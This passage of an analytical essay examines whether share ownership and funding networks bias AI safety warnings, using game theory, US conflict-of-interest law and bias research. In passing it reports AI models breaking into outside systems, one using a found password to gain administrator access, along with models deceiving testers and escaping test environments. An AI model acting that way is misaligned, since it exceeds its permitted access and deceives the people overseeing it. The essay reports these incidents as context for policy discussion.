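But investors who pay 21 times revenue are paying for years of growth. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A binding slowdown would interrupt that plan and probably cost shareholders more than they gained from weaker competition.

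Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A company would say this if it wanted to restrict its rivals, but also if it was sincerely worried and afraid of being overtaken.

Critics are on firmer ground when they point to Anthropic's political spending. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the *Stanford Review*, reports that Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Congressman Ted Lieu's campaign and the largest to Jay Obernolte's. Both introduced AI bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. (Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so rankings like these count gifts from employees and political committees.)

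Money like this may get lawmakers to listen to Anthropic on details, such as which safety tests a law requires and who may run them. That seems a more realistic danger than a plot to frighten the country into regulation, because the company would have trouble controlling the resulting rules. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence.

### Did a movement organise the warnings?

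Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many consider AI the greatest threat to humanity's future. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour against the movement.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", believed the usual account of Coxon's resignation until his son looked into it. Goertzel (2026) then argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had made up his mind before he joined the industry and who timed his resignation. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works. A year later he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship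 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours had for years been telling young people to join AI companies and change them from within.

Goertzel's essay is less harsh than its title suggests. He writes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that trying to change a company from within "isn't a stupid idea". He also admits that the exact size of the scholarship is now gossip, because the records no longer seem to be public. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities.

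Parker Thayer, who has worked for the same group, found that well-known AI doomers had shared Coxon's post within minutes. He wrote on X that it looked like the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer pointed out that Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose money supports many of these people, had both invested in Anthropic.

Wang more broadly alleges "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a charity that had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. The other, Steven Adler, once worked at an institute whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist. But that institute exists to promote technological progress, which fits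 poorly with the accusation.

These articles show that the members of a network know and fund each other. They don't show that anyone planned the events of the summer. Nobody in the network made OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, and the letter's organisers openly named the nonprofits that helped them. A fast response doesn't prove planning, since environmental groups also have press releases ready soon after an oil spill. Coefficient Giving funds so much AI safety work that a reporter could find a financial tie behind almost any statement on the subject, whether or not anyone had coordinated it.

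Goertzel's evidence also weakens the idea that the warnings serve shareholdings. If Coxon was already worried in 2021, he was worried before he worked at any AI company or received its shares. A slowdown would also hurt Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investments, and Moskovitz has already moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. But Goertzel is right that many people took Coxon for a programmer who became alarmed by what he saw at work. Coxon's earlier views affect how much we can learn from his warning.

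### When a motive counts as evidence

A dentist who recommends a filling earns money from it, and the tooth may still have a hole. Showing that someone profits from a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. It can show that the person would have made the claim anyway, in which case hearing it tells us very little. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance they would warn if the danger is real ÷ chance they would warn if it isn't)

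Suppose that a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. With invented numbers for four kinds of speaker, a warning would have these effects:

| Speaker | Would warn if the danger is real | Would warn if it isn't | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with nothing to gain | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Someone who profits from warning | 90% | 80% | 11% |
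| Someone convinced years earlier | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| Someone who loses money by warning | 40% | 2% | 69% |

The profiteer's warning barely changes the reader's estimate, but it doesn't push it below 10%. If a critic proves that Amodei warns for profit, people have a reason to ignore him, but they still have to look at the other evidence. Coxon belongs partly in the last two rows. He gave up unvested shares and argued against the value of those he kept, but if Goertzel is right, he might have reached the same conclusion regardless of what he saw at OpenAI.

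Motives matter most when we have to take someone's word for something. Hubinger's 10% is his own judgement, so readers can reasonably ask what might have influenced it. Motives matter less for the break-ins, which other people can investigate. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models got into real outside systems during security tests, and that one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access. Artem Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that such cases have generally been security incidents, and that better security may be the more attainable place to start. He and Coxon can disagree about what the break-ins mean while both accepting that they happened.

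Anyone who discounts warnings because the people giving them have money at stake should discount reassurance for the same reason. Huang's wealth depends on companies continuing to buy chips, Musk competes with Anthropic, and Goertzel founded his own AI venture. It helps to look for people with less at stake, such as Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers alive, who stayed out of the big technology companies. He also warns of extinction, though other serious researchers put the risk near zero.

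Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public that self-improving AI could cause extinction while boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus gives this some support. Tegmark's complaint is about what the company does, and it doesn't require the warnings to be false; the conduct he describes is much worse than hype if they are true.

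## The case for rules that bind everyone

Anthropic's leaders could answer Tegmark that if they stopped building self-improving AI, a rival would build it instead. Some people accept that answer and want rules that apply to everyone. They conclude that voluntary restraint will never be enough, because a company that holds back loses ground to its rivals, and one employee's decision about shares changes even less.

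Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that this view had spread to the top of the industry by the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. Both companies were asking for measures that would also bind their rivals.

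### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In an example with invented numbers, two AI companies can either race or slow down as they compete for a market worth 10 points. If they make the same choice, they get 5 each, but a company that races alone gets 9 and leaves its rival with 1. Each company that races also makes a catastrophe more likely, and that added risk takes 3 points off both companies' scores.

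| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B slows down, A gets 5 by slowing down and 6 by racing. If B races, A gets −2 by slowing down and −1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get −1 each, when they could have had 5 each by slowing down.

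A promise to slow down doesn't change these numbers, so each company would gain by breaking it. Suppose a government imposes a 2-point fine on any company that races. Racing alone would then earn 4 points, which is less than the 5 from slowing down together. Racing against a rival that also races would earn −3, which is worse than the −2 from slowing down alone. Each company would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other does.

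The fine only works if the government can catch cheats. In this example a company gains 1 point by racing, so if inspectors caught a third of the cheats, the fine would have to be more than 3 points. This is why Coxon's proposed limit on training came with an international agency to check the chips.

This result can occur without greed. The 10 points could stand for influence over how AI develops, which a careful company might want purely because it distrusts its rivals. If every Anthropic employee gave away their shares, the company would still have that reason to race.

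The result depends on how great the danger is. If each racing company reduced both companies' payoffs by 5 points instead of 3, a company would do better by slowing down, whatever its rival did. It would get 5 instead of 4 if its rival also slowed down, and −4 instead of −5 if its rival raced. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is above 10% should at least ask whether their company is in this position. If it is, they can't justify racing by saying that their rivals won't stop.

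The table also leaves out everyone who doesn't work for A or B. The two companies might be content to race even if the other eight billion people who share the danger would not want them to. That is a good reason for governments, rather than the companies, to set the limit. A private agreement between the companies to slow down might also break competition law.

A national law can't solve the whole problem. Axios notes that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if only the United States slows down, so governments face much the same incentives as companies do. Axios also reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Many of the voters and officials who would have to accept a slowdown would therefore lose money from it.

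### Government officials must step aside or sell

Even with a binding limit on the pace of development, someone has to decide whether a particular model is safe to release. A safety lead might own $5 million of shares in her employer, a listed AI company that can't release a model without her approval. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $500,000. Other fields have dealt with similar conflicts of interest for decades without relying on each person's conscience.

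American federal officials face the harshest penalties. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for them to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or business partner. Giving advice counts as taking part. A wilful breach carries up to five years in prison.

Small holdings are exempt. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000 of listed shares for matters that directly involve the company. Officials may own up to $25,000 of shares in companies that a matter affects only indirectly, and up to $50,000 in funds that specialise in the industry. A married couple with $8,000 each in the same company are over the $15,000 limit. An official whose shares rise from below the limit to $17,500 has to step aside, sell the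 excess or get a waiver.

The safety lead's shares are worth 333 times the $15,000 limit, so under this law she could not approve the release or advise on it unless she sold nearly all of them. Stepping aside works well in government because the colleague who takes over usually has no stake in the company. Her colleagues at an AI company probably own its shares too, so the decision would have to go to an outsider.

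According to FindLaw, officials who have to sell can defer capital gains tax if they first obtain a Certificate of Divestiture and then move the money into permitted investments, such as government bonds or diversified funds. If nearly all of the $5 million were taxable gain, an official could put off paying about $1.2 million in federal tax. The safety lead couldn't defer tax this way, because she works for a private company.

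An official can also keep the shares and ask for a waiver. Under the U.S. Code, the person who appointed the official must first decide that the holding is too small to compromise the official's work. An expert on a government advisory committee can get a waiver more easily, if "the need for the individual's services outweighs the potential for a conflict".

David Sacks received ethics waivers as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Weiss (2025) reports in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that he and his investment firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million his own. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes a White House memo from March 2025 that waived "any conflict of interest" in general policy on digital assets. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks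 under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that Sacks also sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies connected to AI.

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called these "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. He may well have lost money, but that doesn't show whether the investments he kept could influence him. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, nobody could check the claims in the crypto waiver because his financial disclosure form was not public.

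The weakness of such waivers is that the official who grants one usually wants the person in the job. If the AI company's chief executive could grant waivers, the safety lead would probably get one.

Section 208 doesn't cover the president, who would sign or veto any bill to slow AI down. *Trump’s AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Trump has kept buying and selling stocks in office and has not put his assets in a blind trust. The report also describes his family's business as increasingly intertwined with the AI boom.

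### Auditors may own nothing

Auditors check companies' accounts so that investors can rely on them. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), auditors aren't independent if they or their immediate family have "any direct investment" in the company they are auditing. Options count, and there is no minimum, so even one share disqualifies an auditor. The main exceptions are narrow. For example, an auditor may own a little of the company through a diversified fund, and an auditor who inherits shares in the company has 30 days to get rid of them after learning about them and gaining the right to sell.

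The safety lead would fail this test, and selling all their shares wouldn't help, because an auditor also can't be an employee of the company. But the rule lets the company's finance director own shares. The finance director prepares the accounts, and someone outside the company with no stake in it checks them.

An AI company could work the same way. The safety lead would keep her $5 million and recommend a release, but an outside examiner who owned no shares would also have to approve it. This may be the most practical model for AI, because companies wouldn't need to find safety experts who own none of their stock. But outside review can fail. Companies pay their auditors, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company.

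### Medical researchers must disclose

American rules for publicly funded health research are less strict about shares. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (2011), which covers research contracts, researchers must tell their institution about related interests in a listed company if their shares and the past year's pay from it total more than $5,000, and about any related shares in a private company. The institution then decides whether the interest could "directly and significantly affect" the research.

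If a researcher's financial interest could affect the research, the institution has to manage the conflict. It might disclose the interest publicly, appoint an independent monitor, move the researcher to other work or require them to sell the investment. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, some conflicts must be eliminated, but researchers can often keep an investment while MIT manages the conflict.

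If the safety lead were a professor testing a drug company's product, her $5 million stake would be 1,000 times the threshold. Her university would probably make her sell or take her off the study. But the rule exempts shares in a researcher's own employer if it is a for-profit company, so as an employee of the AI company, she wouldn't have to declare her stake.

Outside review reduces the risk of this exemption. Drug company scientists often own shares in the company whose drugs they test, but the company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence. No federal law requires AI companies to get similar approval for a new model, so copying the medical rule would leave the safety lead's decision almost unchecked.

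Disclosure is at least easy. If a company published that the person approving its model owned $5 million of its shares, outsiders would know to look closely at the decision, though disclosure might not make anyone's advice less biased.

### What AI organisations require

Anthropic bars members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust from directly holding its stock. The trust has a special class of shares that lets it elect company directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements "designed to insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". When it announced a later appointment, Anthropic wrote that new trustees "have no financial stake" in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

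The safety lead couldn't become a trustee while she held her shares, but the trust's rule wouldn't stop her approving releases. Trustees elect directors, directors oversee managers, and managers decide when to release a model, so the rule applies to people who influence that decision only indirectly. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the company had published the trust's details, raised another worry, that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust. It matters less that trustees have no financial stake if people with large stakes can take away the trustees' powers.

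OpenAI shows why a rule that covers only shares in the employer isn't enough. Altman had no OpenAI shares in early 2026, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company's restructuring, says he has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. One is Helion Energy, which was in talks to sell OpenAI power. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also had stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Section 208 would treat these stakes much like OpenAI shares, because it covers any financial interest that a person's decision affects.

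Outside groups that test AI models have policies closer to the auditors' rule. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with "a financial interest in an organization we are evaluating" from working on that evaluation. Apollo charges AI companies a market rate for its work but won't accept payment that depends on the result. If the safety lead left her company for Apollo and kept her shares, she could evaluate other companies' models but not her former employer's.

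METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could escape their developers' control, takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. This protects it from the dependence on AI fortunes that Stan describes, but it also turns down what may become one of the largest sources of money for AI safety. For its assessments of companies, METR promises to mitigate conflicts "where possible" and to disclose any that remain, which leaves more room for judgement than Apollo's policy does. METR also hires people from the companies it studies, including Engels, who left Google DeepMind this year.

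The American government's AI testing centre, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department, so section 208 applies to its employees. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff have been answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A boss who wants a particular answer can still put pressure on someone who owns no shares.

### Changing how companies pay safety staff

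AI companies could avoid much of this trouble by not giving shares to the people who judge their models. Carlsmith considered two versions, one in which nobody at a frontier company holds shares and one in which only the safety staff get cash instead. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At that rate, replacing the shares of 200 safety staff with cash would cost $300 million a year. A company with Anthropic's revenue, about $67 billion a year, could afford that.

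If the company paid the safety lead in cash instead of shares, a lower share price would not directly cost her anything. She might still fear losing a very good salary, so the company could also promise her two years' pay if it dismissed her. But paying only the safety staff in cash would leave the largest conflicts in place, because they usually advise executives who own far more shares than they do. A 10% fall from Anthropic's listing price would cost its founders about $2 billion each on average.

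Another possibility is a blind trust, in which the owner hands investments to an independent manager, who trades them without telling the owner what the trust holds. This would not remove the conflict at first, because the safety lead would know that the trust held the $5 million of her employer's shares she had just put in. The conflict ends only when the manager sells the shares and tells her so. Federal ethics rules therefore treat the original investments as a conflict until the manager has sold them or they are worth less than $1,000. At Anthropic, a manager would also have to wait for the lock-up to end, so the safety lead could do about as well by selling the shares herself on the first permitted day.

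Companies could also delay pay and take it back if something goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators required banks to hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses for several years and to keep the right to reclaim bonuses already paid.

Suppose the AI company holds the safety lead's $5 million of shares for five years, and she will lose them all if investigators find she hid a serious risk. Hiding a bad test result would let the company release its model on time and raise her shares' value to $5.5 million. She would gain $500,000 but could lose the original $5 million, so in money alone, hiding the result pays only if the chance of getting caught is below one in eleven.

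This is a much better incentive than ordinary shares provide, but it fails for the worst outcome, because if the model kills everyone, nobody will be left to take her shares back. It could still discourage people from hiding smaller failures, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, and those failures may be the best warning anyone gets of a larger one.

A company that can take back $5 million might also use that power against an employee who criticises it. An independent panel should therefore decide whether she hid a risk, and reporting a danger to the authorities should never count against her. (Whistleblower laws give some protection here, but with gaps.)

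### Would strict rules drive out the experts?

Few people understand the most capable AI models well enough to judge them, and many who do have worked at AI companies and own shares in them. If the rules are too strict, the government and outside evaluators may have to hire people who know much less.

According to FindLaw, the tax deferral for officials who sell assets to avoid conflicts of interest exists partly to help with "attracting and retaining highly qualified personnel". But the U.S. Code section that grants it, *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, excludes special government employees, who are temporary advisers meant to work no more than 130 days a year (Senator Warren's office, 2025). An AI expert who would join the government for a few months but not for a whole career therefore can't use the deferral. Congress could extend it to these advisers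 at fairly low cost.

The objection is strongest when people can't sell their shares. If the safety lead worked at Anthropic and wanted to join CAISSI in December 2026, most of her shares would still be under the lock-up. She couldn't work on Anthropic's models. She might not be able to work on OpenAI's either, because a decision about a close rival could affect Anthropic's share price. The Office of Government Ethics gives the example of an adviser who may review a new drug despite owning $20,000 of shares in the company that makes the only competing drug. The limit for that kind of indirect interest is $25,000, far below the $5 million she holds.

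A waiver could be reasonable in her case if it were public, covered only her work on rivals' models and ended as soon as she could sell. Such a waiver would be very different from letting an official keep hundreds of investments for as long as he holds the job.

The objection is weaker when people can sell their shares. The safety lead would move $5 million from one company's stock into other investments and lose only the chance that the stock does better. Some experts would still refuse, especially if they expected the share price to double. But auditors have been completely barred from owning their clients' stock for decades, and accounting firms still find people to hire. Auditors don't usually start with most of their wealth in a client's stock, though.

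AI companies have a further reason to want a common rule. If only Anthropic barred the people who approve its models from owning shares, some would leave for OpenAI, and Anthropic would be worse off. If every frontier company had to follow the rule, none could use stock to poach those people for the same job. A company could still offer them stock to take a job making models more powerful, so they would need cash pay of similar value to that stock.

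Individuals can probably do something about their own conflicts of interest before governments act. The safety lead could tell her employer today how much she owns, ask for an outsider to approve the release as well, and sell when the lock-up ends. Her company would fall no further behind its rivals unless the outsider found a good reason to delay. People who favour binding rules sometimes conclude that individuals can do little without them, but that is much more plausible for slowing down AI, where the first company to slow down may fall behind its rivals.

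## Does owning shares distort judgement?

The rules for officials, auditors and medical researchers are based on the idea that money can sway people who are trying to be honest. Psychologists have tested this idea many times, mostly on students, and medical researchers have compared drug trials with different sponsors. There seems to be no similar study of people who own shares in AI companies, so most of the useful evidence comes from other fields.

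### How shares could mislead an honest person

Suppose a researcher owns $3 million of shares in the AI company she works for, and her team has to decide whether a new model is safe to release. If a delay cut the share price by a fifth, she would lose $600,000.

An employee who owns shares in her company could be sincere and still misjudge the safety of its model because of that money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model passes ten safety tests and fails ten, and that two results in each group are wrong. She doesn't want to believe the failures, so she rechecks them and correctly finds two false alarms, but she feels no urge to recheck the passes and misses two real problems. She reports eight problems when there are ten, even though every check she made was sound.

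Someone who owns shares in the company may also want stronger evidence for bad news than for good. If the model deceives its testers in three conversations out of a thousand, she could reasonably call that a warning sign or a fluke. If she badly wants to release the model, she will find it easier to believe it was a fluke.

Her idea of what is normal may change too. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If the researcher accepted three deceptive conversations in a thousand last time, accepting five this time may seem like a small step, although five would have horrified her when she joined. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar point about the 10% chance of extinction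 that some researchers give. Inside an AI company the figure can sound ordinary, but almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane or a drug. But people can get used to a number they discuss every day whether or not they own shares.

The $600,000 overstates how much a purely selfish person would care about the decision. If the researcher's opinion has a one-in-a-hundred chance of delaying the release, speaking up costs her $6,000 on average, which isn't much to someone with $3 million. The share price may also recover once the model comes out, and a dangerous release could hurt it more than a delay. But bias doesn't depend on this kind of calculation, because she would hope the model is safe even if she had no say in the decision.

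### What happens when people take a side

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of students argued over a lawsuit. One student, chosen at random, played an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same testimony, then privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, earning a bonus if they were close. The students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more on average than those playing the driver. They had nothing to gain from inflating their guesses, so they probably believed them.

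The bias seems to form while people read the evidence. When pairs of students negotiated a settlement, 28% failed to reach one if they knew which side they were on before reading the testimony, compared with 6% if they found out afterward. Employees of AI companies nearly always know who pays them before they see a test result. A safety team could partly reduce this bias by writing down, before it runs a test, which results would stop the release.

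Babcock and Loewenstein found the same bias outside the laboratory, among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side named nearby districts it considered comparable to its own, and salaries in the districts the unions chose averaged about $700 a year more than in those the boards chose. Neither side had to say anything false. An Anthropic employee could make the same mistake by always comparing the company with its least careful rival.

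Professional training doesn't seem to eliminate the bias. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and they approved its accounts 29% of the time. The other half imagined working for an outside investor, and they approved the accounts 21% of the time.

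That difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations didn't differ significantly between the two groups. But the auditors knew the clients were imaginary and the study was about bias. They had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after the Enron scandal, so they had more reason than most to be careful. It's a little worrying that an imaginary client could influence them at all.

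### Is it the money or the job?

Moore and colleagues then looked at what causes the bias. In an experiment with 112 people, groups made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each negotiated the sale of a company. The advisers also gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned $3 extra if it was close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

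The advisers knew they were biased but greatly underestimated how much. Those working for buyers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

Some of the advisers earned more if their client got a better price, while others got $9 whatever happened. The difference in pay did not significantly affect their private valuations, and even the advisers on a fixed fee favoured their own side. In another experiment, with 112 more people, every adviser had a fixed fee and the bias appeared again. If AI companies are similar, a researcher who sells all her shares but stays in her job may keep much of her bias.

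That conclusion needs some caution, however. The pay experiment had only 56 advisers, split into six groups, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The sums were also tiny, about the price of lunch, and $600,000 would probably influence people more.

Still, people at AI companies have many reasons besides owning shares to want their work to be a good idea. Qureshi describes off-the-record interviews in which researchers at frontier companies gave motives such as optimism about humanity's future, fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass" and a wish to build humanity's worthy successor. A delay would also disappoint their friends at work. A person who has told their family that joining Anthropic was the right thing to do may find it painful to change their mind, even if they own no shares.

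People outside the companies aren't neutral either. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." A student said that academics who talk about AI rapidly improving itself risk looking like crackpots. Safety charities may have the opposite bias, since frightened donors probably give more. Selling shares removes one source of bias, a large one for someone who holds $3 million of them, but is unlikely to make a person impartial.

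### Does admitting the conflict help?

Carlsmith has written openly about the conflict of interest his Anthropic shares create. Experiments suggest that disclosing such a conflict may make some advisers behave worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked 147 students to estimate or advise on the value of jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while the students they advised saw it for about ten seconds from a few feet away. Some advisers earned more when the other student guessed accurately, and some earned more when the guess was too high. In a second experiment, which Cain describes in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 261 people did a similar exercise with the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. The average advice was:

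| How the adviser earned more | Value of a coin jar | Price of a house |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16.48 | about $204,000 |
| From high guesses, without disclosing this | $20.16 | about $236,000 |
| From high guesses, after disclosing this | $24.16 | about $255,000 |

The jars actually held $18.16 on average. Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their guesses were off by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 for students whose advisers had hidden the conflict.

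Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, and that they felt less guilty about exaggerating because they had given a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports their later experiments on both explanations.

These advisers mostly knew they were exaggerating. When they could earn money for accurate private estimates, those who had disclosed a conflict valued the jars at $16.95 on average, and those with no conflict at $15.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The coin experiment therefore shows how disclosure affects people who are willing to mislead a stranger. An AI researcher who believes that a model is safe may have no urge to exaggerate.

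The advisers were also anonymous, whereas people like Carlsmith have reputations to protect. For *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers did have reputations to protect. They warn that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that other experiments have found benefits, but argue that disclosure often works in them only because it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

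Carlsmith's readers are probably better off knowing about his shares, but neither he nor they have any reason to think that the disclosure has made his judgement more accurate.

### Drug trials

Medicine has much more evidence about real decisions. The latest version of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the company's product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 non-sponsored studies found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored ones to find the same.

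The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The usual signs of a badly run trial didn't explain the difference between sponsored and other studies. Sponsored studies more often reported that patients and doctors didn't know who was getting which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that a psychiatric drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had sponsored the trial. The paper compared trials of exactly the same drugs, so companies having better drugs to test would not explain the difference. In an example from ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac, another antidepressant, in 12 of the 14 trials that only Effexor's manufacturer funded, but in just one of three trials with different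 funding.

Oostrom found that publication bias was an important cause, meaning that unflattering trials were less likely to be published. Sponsored drugs also tended to face weaker competitors. These are mostly choices about what to test and what to publish, and a scientist who owns no shares can help a company make them. AI companies make similar choices when they decide which dangers to test for, which older model to compare a new one with and which results to release. Banning safety researchers from owning shares would leave most of that problem in place.

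*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* is closer to the situation of an employee with a stake. It covers 195 drug trials published in 2013. Results were positive in 78% of trials where a lead investigator had personal financial ties to the industry, and in 52% of trials where none did. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for who funded each trial.

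This still doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. The most common tie was payment for advice, and companies may prefer to pay experts who already like their drugs. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research (2025)* calls this "industrial selection", in which a company supports researchers with convenient opinions without interfering in their work. Hiring may have a similar effect at AI companies. Someone who thinks building superintelligence is indefensible probably won't apply to OpenAI, so the staff will be more comfortable with the work than other researchers, even if owning shares has no effect on them.

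### What AI researchers believe

If shares made people complacent, we might expect researchers at AI companies to worry less than other researchers do. Surveys give mixed answers.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether people generally overstate the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average was 3.57 for people in industry, 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. People in industry were the most dismissive, as the theory predicts, but there were fewer than 20 of them and their average was only slightly higher than the academics'. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so they had probably been worried before they joined the field.

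Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on a 2024 survey of 1,013 AI experts. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This gap could arise because working for a company makes people trust companies too much, or because people who distrust companies avoid working for them.

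The interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger suggest the opposite. The researchers at frontier companies took the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself more seriously than the academics did, and discussed it regularly at work. But only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and people who think a lot about this danger may have been more willing to talk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in industry, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. However, the forecasts were about AI progress, not danger, and only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked for one of five leading AI companies.

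None of these surveys reports how many shares people owned, so they can't separate the effect of owning shares from the effect of someone's job. Academics may own AI shares, and some people in industry work for companies that would gain little from a new model.

Judging by his estimate, Hubinger's shares don't seem to have made him complacent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is well above the median, even though it covers only the death of everyone within the next decade. The survey set no time limit and also counted outcomes that people could survive.

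### Why are senior staff more worried?

In a reply to Coxon, reported by Nolan, Marks said that senior people were more worried than junior staff. Senior people presumably also own the most shares, since they joined earlier and earn more. If owning more shares made people worry less, they should be less worried than junior staff.

His remark is one insider's impression, and senior staff differ from junior staff in more than the shares they own. They may see alarming results that junior staff don't. Many of Anthropic's earliest employees also joined because they were already afraid of AI, and they might be even more worried if they owned no shares.

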